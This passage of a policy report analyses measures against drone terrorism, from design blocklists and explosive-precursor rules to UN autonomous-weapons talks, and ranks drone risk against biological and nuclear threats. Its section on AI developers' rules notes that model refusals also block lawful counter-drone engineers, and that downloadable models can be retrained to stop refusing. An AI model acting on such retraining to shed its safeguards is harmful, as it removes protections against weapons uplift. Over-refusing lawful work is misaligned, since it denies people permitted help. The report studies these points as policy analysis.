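Their remaining proposal concerns 3D printing, which they consider a cheaper and easier way to modify a drone than writing software for autonomous flight. Governments would keep a shared list of prohibited designs for drone parts, and file-sharing sites and printer manufacturers would block them. Thingiverse, the largest site for printable designs, already scans uploads for guns. Drone parts are harder to screen because many have ordinary uses, so Paterson and Khalil want a narrow list that does not punish hobbyists. The list would need protection because it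 would reveal which designs governments find most worrying. The gun filters show that blocking is technically possible, but Paterson and Khalil give no evidence that it has reduced the number of printed guns.

The brief justifies all this by citing a sharp rise in drone plots over five years. It describes cases including two American plots in 2024, one in Belgium in October 2025 and the arrest of seven people in Queensland a month later, but gives no yearly count, so it is hard to tell how steep the rise is. The Australian Federal Police, who made the Queensland arrests, fund the project that produced the brief.

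### Explosives and their ingredients

All four of those plots allegedly involved explosives. Shops sell drones but not bombs, so controls on explosives may do more to prevent armed drone attacks than any rule about drones. These controls lower the attempt rate when they make a plotter give up, and the success rate when they expose him through a purchase or leave him with a device that does not work.

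The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) restricts sales to the public of chemicals that people can turn into explosives. It also requires sellers to check buyers and report suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts. Governments must screen applicants, including for a criminal record, before issuing a licence for a restricted substance, according to EUbusiness. Lawful users face paperwork and delays, and some can no longer buy a product they used to buy.

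The European Commission set up a programme in June 2020 to monitor the regulation's results, but the programme's existence does not show that the regulation works. The many foiled bombings in Crenshaw and colleagues' data are indirect and mildly favourable evidence. Less favourably, the Queensland suspects allegedly had 20 kilograms of explosive material.

An attacker can get around drone rules by changing the means of delivery, but this does not get him around controls on explosives. If he cannot get explosives for a drone, he cannot get them for a car bomb or a suicide vest either. He can still use a gun or drive a truck into a crowd.

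### Bulk purchases

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind *Slaughterbots*, made a wider proposal in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022). He argued that governments have to control the physical machines, because nobody can recall software once it has spread. Russell saw no obvious way to stop people making a few autonomous weapons at home, but he did not think a few would be very different from remote-controlled ones. He expected either kind to raise the casualties of an atrocity from tens to hundreds. He was more worried about autonomous weapons in large numbers, which he thought could cause tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions.

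He asked manufacturers of civilian drones to verify their customers, build in geofencing and fit hardware switches that can disable a drone. Governments would watch for anyone collecting large numbers of parts or setting up an assembly line. These measures would mostly lower the severity of attacks, because they might prevent an attacker from assembling two thousand drones but would do little to stop one who has two.

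Russell's models for drone controls are the limits on how much uranium a person may own and the checks that keep industrial chemicals out of weapons. Uranium is a poor comparison because it has few private buyers, while farmers, schools and light-show companies have good reasons to order many drones. The European rules on explosive ingredients are a closer comparison because they cover ordinary goods and sellers have to report only suspicious sales.

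A reporting rule limited to bulk orders need not take much police time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 20,000 bulk orders a year, sellers report 2 per cent of them, and each report takes ten hours to check. The checks would take 4,000 hours a year, or about two officers working full-time. If the rule covered a million individual sales instead, the same assumptions would require more than a hundred officers, who would spend nearly all their time checking harmless purchases such as birthday presents.

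Islamic State's purchases give some idea of how such a rule might perform. They were large enough to notice, but the group made them through front companies, which look like ordinary customers. Sellers would have had to ask who was behind an order as well as check the name on it.

### AI developers' rules

Large AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, forbid people to use their models to develop weapons, and train the models to refuse such requests. These measures are meant to lower the attempt rate among people who could not manage without help, and the success rate among those who try anyway. They also hinder lawful users. An engineer who designs nets to catch drones has to ask many of the same questions as an attacker, and the model may refuse to answer either of them.

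It is hard to know whether the rules work, because attack counts leave out plots that ended with a refusal. The attackers in the three American cases of 2025 still used AI, though Kempkey and colleagues saw little sign that it helped them much. This could be because refusals were effective or because the models had little to add.

The rules are weakest for models that anyone can download, because users can run them on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them, and retrain them to stop refusing requests. Russell also wanted computer scientists' professional societies to prohibit members from developing software that can choose to kill people. This would not cover everything an attacker could use, since a company could still develop software that lets its camera drones follow a person.

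### Weapons from governments

All these measures assume that terrorists have to buy civilian products and adapt them. Russell accepted that controls on civilian drones are pointless if armed groups can get finished weapons from a manufacturer. His example was the Kargu, a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM, which advertised it as capable of autonomous strikes. Citing the UN, he wrote that non-state actors received Kargus and that the drones were used in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo. The example is ambiguous because the forces concerned were fighting for the UN-recognised government, and it is uncertain whether any of the drones chose a target autonomously.

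Armed groups can get weapons from a government through theft, corrupt sales or deliberate transfer. Careful record-keeping and guarded depots reduce theft and corrupt sales, but they do not stop a government from arming its allies, as Iran has done with the Houthis and Hezbollah.

Russell suggested a design rule that would limit the damage in both cases. Armies would build remote-controlled weapons that nobody could make autonomous by changing the software. A small group that obtained a thousand of them could then use only as many as it had pilots for. But armies want autonomy to protect against jamming, and Ukraine, for one, is unlikely to accept hardware that rules it out.

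### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states and protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule.

The texts have said little about terrorists. The preamble to the UN General Assembly's resolution of 1 December 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, expresses concern about proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", but the paragraphs that ask states to act don't mention it.

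The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that month's draft from the convention's Group of Governmental Experts, had a more useful provision. It said states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It would also require states to prevent and suppress violations by anyone under their jurisdiction. The draft did not name non-state armed groups, but some of its duties applied to all parties to an armed conflict, which can include insurgents. Two people plotting an attack in a peaceful city are not a party to an armed conflict, so ordinary criminal law would have to deal with them.

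On 3 September 2026 the group's chair deleted a paragraph on manufacturing, apparently this one. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Armenia would have liked the draft to cover the transfer and diversion of such weapons. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye asks the meeting to record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities.

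The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch counts 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, but complains that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which lost its references to design and development. Days later, Russia told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

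In October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly for negotiations. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026)). Before the convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibited them (Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026)).

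The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Brazil's ambassador said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had proposed immediate negotiations.

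### Would a treaty affect terrorists?

Russell argues that a treaty that stops manufacturers from mass-producing these weapons would also limit what terrorists can get, even though it binds only states, because terrorists cannot mass-produce the weapons themselves. If governments fail to keep military weapons out of terrorists' hands, as Scharre assumes they will, that failure matters less when there are fewer weapons.

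The answer is sound, but it depends on which states join. Suppose governments hold a million autonomous weapons designed to attack people, and one in 10,000 goes missing each year. Armed groups would then get 100 a year. A treaty that removed 90 per cent of the stock would cut that to 10, but one that removed only 10 per cent, because the countries with the rest refused to join, would cut it only to 90. The states that voted against negotiations in October include some of the leading developers of these weapons, so the smaller reduction looks more likely for now. A single deliberate shipment like the roughly 150 drones that Ukraine reportedly sent to Syrian rebels would more than offset that reduction of 10 weapons a year.

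The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines suggests that a treaty can restrict the arms trade even without the major powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet open trade in these mines almost stopped. Armed groups kept using mines, but largely ones they made themselves. If a treaty on autonomous weapons had the same effect, small attacks with home-made drones would continue, but the thousands of finished weapons needed for a catastrophic attack would become harder to obtain. The comparison may be too hopeful, since armies had come to regard mines as dispensable and are only beginning to adopt autonomous weapons.

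A treaty's effect depends on its wording as well as on which states join. Even the paragraph in the December 2025 draft covered only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. An army can lawfully use a drone that recognises enemy vehicles on a battlefield, so the draft would have let it stockpile thousands of them, and a thief could still turn them on civilian traffic. The Red Cross has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that directly target people, the type most dangerous to a crowd.

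A rule on transfers would help with the rest, and the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a model for one. It forbids members to transfer such weapons to any state or "non-State entity". The experts could copy that clause into the new instrument before their mandate ends in 2028, though it would bind only governments that accept it.

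## How the danger ranks against other catastrophic risks

A government has to rank dangers to decide how to divide a limited budget between, for example, counter-drone equipment and vaccines. The ranking depends on the measure it uses, because a threat with the highest expected deaths per year can also be among the least likely to kill millions.

### Three measures, three orders

Take three imaginary threats to a country.

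| Threat (all numbers invented) | Frequency and toll | Expected deaths per year | Yearly chance of an event that kills thousands or more | Yearly chance of an event that kills millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attacks with guns, vehicles and drones | 5 a year, 10 deaths each | 50 | None | None |
| A very large conventional attack | One in 200 years, 3,000 deaths | 15 | 1 in 200 | None |
| A deliberately released pathogen | One in a million years, 20 million deaths | 20 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

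Each threat ranks first on one measure. A police chief might reasonably rank them by expected deaths, and an insurer by the chance of thousands of deaths. People who study global catastrophes care mostly about the last column, where small attacks do not appear.

The pathogen's row is the least reliable. If the true chance were one in 100,000 a year, the expected toll would be 200 deaths a year, and the pathogen would rank first on that measure too. We cannot use the historical record to distinguish that probability from the one in the table, because under either, the most likely number of such attacks so far is zero. Much of the disagreement about rankings comes from uncertain estimates like this one.

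In a book chapter on military uses of AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke count an event as a global catastrophe only if it kills at least a million people across several regions, over a period of minutes to several years. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, less than 1/300 of that threshold.

### Machines, pathogens and bombs

Deaths from drones or vehicles grow roughly in line with the number of machines. An attacker who wants ten times as many deaths needs about ten times as many drones, and more than that if people take shelter. (A hacked fleet of cars is a partial exception, because one intrusion could affect them all.)

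A pathogen can spread without any further effort by the attacker. If each infected person infects *R* others, the number of new infections after *n* rounds is

*new infections = people infected at the start × R^n*

If ten people are infected at the start and each case infects two others (an *R* of 2), more than ten million people catch the disease in the twentieth round of transmission. Going from 100 deaths to ten million would take 100,000 times as many drones, but a disease that doubles every round needs only about 17 more rounds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how governments should handle advanced AI, identifies this ability to multiply as what separates biological agents from other weapons of mass destruction.

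An outbreak does not always keep growing. If each infected person infects 0.8 others on average (*R* = 0.8), ten infections lead to only 50 in total (10 ÷ (1 − 0.8)) before the outbreak dies out. Immunity, treatment and caution all lower *R*, so even a dangerous pathogen may infect few people. In the worst case, though, an outbreak would still do far more harm than a fixed number of machines could.

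Chemical weapons do not spread this way. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The toll of a chemical attack depends on how much of the agent the attackers release and how many people the agent reaches, so in this respect a chemical attack resembles a drone attack.

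A single nuclear weapon can cause mass casualties, without spreading as a pathogen does. Maas and colleagues give death tolls of at least 140,000 for Hiroshima and 74,000 for Nagasaki, from bombs that were small by later standards. But terrorists would struggle to get even one. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the US National Academies, which concluded that a terrorist group would need a government's complicity, a failure of its controls or the collapse of the state. By contrast, a group can buy a drone in a shop but would struggle to gather 100,000 of them.

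### Could drones alone cause a global catastrophe?

Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, started with a deliberately crude calculation. If a drone costs $30 and kills at most one person, killing ten billion people would cost $300 billion, even if every drone worked and delivery were free. He thought this was beyond terrorists and superpowers alike. He then took the usual objections to the idea and turned each into a condition that would have to hold before drone swarms became a global risk:

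- Drones cost less than $10 each, and perhaps less than $1.
- They can reach people across very large distances.
- They can get through defences and outnumber their targets.
- A severe global conflict leads governments to build swarms that can kill civilians, and somebody launches them on purpose, by mistake or through a cyber attack.
- Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives at least several years after small robots have good software.

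The last condition is included because some researchers expect superintelligence to arrive before large swarms could be built. AI has advanced quickly since Turchin wrote, around 2018, so a long delay before superintelligence now looks less likely.

The price condition is also far from met. Turchin expected a thousandfold rise in production to cut costs sevenfold, or about 18 per cent for each doubling. He applied this to toy-sized drones that already cost very little. At that rate, bringing a $500 armed drone down to $10 would take about 20 doublings, or a millionfold rise in production. Because Ukraine alone could already make four million drones a year in 2024, expanding production would not be enough, and the weapon would need a different and much cheaper design.

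Turchin put the chance of human extinction through drone swarms at about 1 per cent. He did not derive the figure or say what period it covers, so it cannot be compared with a yearly risk. He thought drones were much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe with several causes, such as a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons.

Maas and colleagues also doubt that swarms will kill a million people in the near future. They think non-state groups are unlikely to be capable of an attack on that scale and would find it hard to prepare one unnoticed. Their argument about governments rests more on cost and supply. They compare Aguirre's estimate of $40 million for 100,000 deaths with estimates of $18 million to $53 million for one North Korean nuclear warhead. Swarms might therefore be competitive for a government that could not get nuclear material, but they would offer little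 to one that already had nuclear weapons.

The chapter's argument about supply is out of date. It relies on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. That forecast presumably meant larger aircraft than the small drones Ukraine makes, but the difference in numbers is still enormous. If half of four million drones each killed one person, as Aguirre's formula assumes, two million people would die. Limited production therefore no longer rules out a global catastrophe caused by a government. It would still be very hard to deliver millions of drones and to attack people who took shelter. The argument about terrorists is almost unaffected, because a larger supply would not help a group that could not hide even 100,000 drones.

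Maas and colleagues consider AI much more dangerous when it is used in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems, because it could make nuclear escalation more likely. They cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the targeted countries. If AI raised the yearly chance of a war on that scale by only one in a million, it would add 285 expected deaths a year, five times the number of people terrorists killed in the West in 2025. Nobody can measure such a small change, and AI that improved communication in a crisis might lower the chance. But the comparison shows why researchers who focus on global catastrophes spend more time on nuclear command than on armed drones.

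### What AI adds to biological attacks

The case for ranking biological attacks above drone attacks is based on the harm a pathogen could cause rather than the harm terrorists have caused with one so far. Kempkey and colleagues quote the think tank CNAS, which says extremists have repeatedly tried biological attacks "but with limited success". AI strengthens the case if it removes the obstacles that limited those attempts.

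The evidence on whether AI helps people carry out biological attacks is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some advanced AI systems without safeguards already outscore experts on many virology tests. A RAND study published in January 2024 found that AI gave no statistically significant help with planning a biological attack. Another RAND study, which Kempkey and colleagues date to December 2025, concluded that newer models could guide people through the technical steps. The two RAND studies used different methods and measured different things, so they do not directly contradict each other.

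Written tests and plans leave out laboratory work, where beginners often fail. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this work with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The researchers registered their methods in advance and had the results judged independently. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

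This is the largest public trial of its kind, and it is a good reason not to assume that AI models with high test scores can turn beginners into competent biologists. It is weaker evidence that AI gives no help at all. If 5 per cent of novices could finish a difficult set of tasks unaided and AI doubled this to 10 per cent, a trial of this size with two equal groups would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. The models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, and a trained biologist might gain more from them than a novice.

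It is uncertain how often anyone could use AI to attempt a biological attack, and how often such an attack would work. Small drone attacks do work, but it is unclear whether they can become very large.

### How researchers rank the routes to catastrophic terrorism

Kempkey and colleagues looked at three ways AI and smaller wars could together make catastrophic terrorism worse. Skills and weapons could pass from war zones to terrorists, AI could help people plan attacks, and AI could help separate groups work together. For each way, they judged how likely each factor of the risk formula is to rise as AI improves.

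| Route | Attempt rate rises | Success rate rises | Severity rises | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and weapons from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Planning with AI | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

The phrases come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use. "Realistic possibility" means a chance of roughly 40 to 50 per cent, "likely" 55 to 75 per cent and "highly likely" 80 to 90 per cent.

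Drones belong mainly to the first route. The researchers expect war-zone experience to help attackers carry out what they already intend, rather than give more people a motive. They cite Thomas Hegghammer's finding that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came back to join a plot at home, but that plots involving them were more likely to kill. They observe that human skill, not AI, has spread from war zones so far. They think attacks could become more severe if software that coordinates swarms starts to spread the same way. Even then, some groups would hold back, because they depend on local people who would turn against them after an indiscriminate massacre.

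The researchers warn that these judgements concern the direction of a change and not its size, which matters for a ranking. Suppose the success rate is certain to rise, but only from 20 to 21 per cent, while severity has a 45 per cent chance of tripling. The change in the success rate would add 5 per cent to expected harm and the possible change in severity would add 90 per cent, but the table would give the success rate the stronger label.

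Hendrycks and colleagues set different priorities. In discussing terrorism, they develop only two dangers, biological weapons and cyber attacks on essential services such as power and water. They mention that next-generation drones might give one government an advantage over another. Both dangers can cause harm far out of proportion to the number of attackers, because a pathogen spreads by infection and an attack on the power grid affects everything that needs electricity. They argue that attackers have the advantage in both cases because cures take time to develop and operators may leave old software unpatched for years.

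The International AI Safety Report, a review for governments led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a similar emphasis partly because it covers general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. This scope excludes most of the specialised software that steers drones and cars, so the low place the report gives drones is not evidence that they are harmless.

A ranking of crimes gave driverless vehicles a much higher place. Caldwell and colleagues (2020), in *AI-enabled future crime*, reported on a workshop whose participants, most of them based in Britain, included people from police and security bodies. Five groups compared possible crimes by the harm they would do, the gain to the criminal, how achievable they were and how hard they would be to stop. The organisers standardised the scores, so that zero was average, and sorted the crimes by

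*concern = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of stopping it) and (harm + gain)*

A very harmful crime that hardly anyone could commit would therefore score low, as would an easy crime that did little damage. Using driverless vehicles as weapons ranked in the highest category, along with fake audio and video, tailored phishing messages, large-scale blackmail, fake news and the disruption of AI-controlled systems.

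Phishing and blackmail seldom kill anyone, so being in the same category does not imply a similar number of deaths. The ranking is also a forecast from 2020, and no terrorist attack using such a vehicle is publicly known so far. The workshop is better evidence of what worried informed people at the time than of how dangerous these vehicles have turned out to be.

### Britain's risk register

The UK government published its latest ranking, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which accompanies it, counts 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios. It lists attacks in public places and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks among the most significant. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has the highest impact score, "catastrophic", and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent. The guide's page on terrorism mentions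 attacks using vehicles, knives, explosives and fire, but not drones.

The scores are easy to misread because officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural disasters over five years, but that of deliberate attacks over two. They use a shorter period for attacks because attackers' plans change faster. A 5 to 25 per cent chance works out at about 1 to 6 per cent a year over five years, but about 2.5 to 13 per cent a year over two. Officials can therefore expect an attack about two and a half times as often as a flood with the same likelihood score.

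The impact scale also stops at "catastrophic", which in the 2023 edition meant anything that killed more than 1,000 people, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. An attack that killed 1,001 people would get the same score as a pandemic that killed half a million. This is sensible for planners, who would need every ambulance in either case, but it means that the register's scores cannot be used to tell a catastrophic attack from a global catastrophe.

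The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) listed "malicious drone incident" under accidents and systems failures instead of terrorism. An earlier version of the entry, *Malicious drone incident*, mentions the 2018 drone sighting at London's Gatwick Airport. The 2023 text, as Unmanned Airspace quotes it, assumes a scenario in which a drone disrupts an airport. The rating for that scenario mostly concerns grounded flights, so it provides little evidence about an armed drone over a crowd, which would presumably come under attacks in public places.

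### Political reaction and escalation

Counting only the people an attack kills may seriously understate the harm. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed far more people than the attacks did. The British method allows for such wider harm in principle, because its seven kinds of impact include changes in public behaviour and damage to the international order, as well as harm to human welfare and the economy.

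Rankings by death toll may understate the danger of drone terrorism, because even a small attack could start a conflict between governments. Turchin warned that drones suit anonymous attacks and "false flag" attacks, in which the attacker makes someone else look responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about cyber attacks that are hard to trace. A government under pressure to respond might blame the wrong country, or blame leaders for an attack that came from their country but that they did not order.

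Small attacks have led to fighting between nuclear powers. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and about two weeks later the two countries were attacking each other with missiles and drones. They agreed to a ceasefire after four days.

Kempkey and colleagues break down the path from a small war to a war between great powers, meaning the most powerful states, into four factors. The same breakdown can be applied to terrorist attacks:

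*yearly chance of a great-power war = attacks per year × share that draw in rival great powers × share of those that escalate × (1 − share that diplomats defuse)*

Suppose a drone attack of disputed origin happens once every five years, one in ten of these attacks draws in rival great powers, and one in twenty of those starts to escalate. If diplomats defuse 95 per cent of the escalating crises, the yearly chance of war is one in 20,000. A war that killed ten million people would then add 500 expected deaths a year. If each attack killed 20 people directly, the direct toll would average four deaths a year, so a ranking by direct deaths would leave out almost all of the expected harm.

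If diplomats defuse 99.9 per cent of the crises instead, the 500 deaths fall to ten. The result depends almost entirely on the share of crises they defuse, which nobody can observe. The Cold War is mildly reassuring, because none of its many proxy conflicts led to a war between the superpowers. But Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded, helped by direct communication and having hours to decide. They think AI could shorten that time, though it might also help governments verify what happened. They judge it somewhat likely that conflicts of this kind will raise the risk of a great-power war, but say the increase may be small.

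Those who would keep drone terrorism low in the ranking reply that attacks with other weapons also provoke political reactions. The gunmen in Kashmir used ordinary weapons, and the 2001 airliner hijackers used knives. If an attack with rifles would have provoked the same response, drones add risk only through the additional attacks they make possible. A biological or nuclear attack would also provoke a reaction, probably a much stronger one. Including political effects for every risk in the ranking might therefore raise all the totals without changing the order.

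Governments also have some control over how they react. After the Leipzig case, Germany closed a Russian consulate and a cultural centre but did not use force. This is a single case in which nobody died, so it is limited evidence of how governments would react to a massacre. Still, if a ranking counts an excessive response as part of the threat, officials who rely on it may spend money on stopping drones when planning a measured response would save more lives.

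The reply is less convincing about attribution. When police catch a gunman at the scene, his identity limits how far suspicion can spread, whereas a drone flown in from elsewhere leaves more room for error or a deliberate lie. Germany took four weeks to name Russia publicly, and after an attack with many deaths a government might not be able to wait that long. Being able to trace a drone quickly and show other governments the evidence would reduce this danger even if it prevented no attacks.
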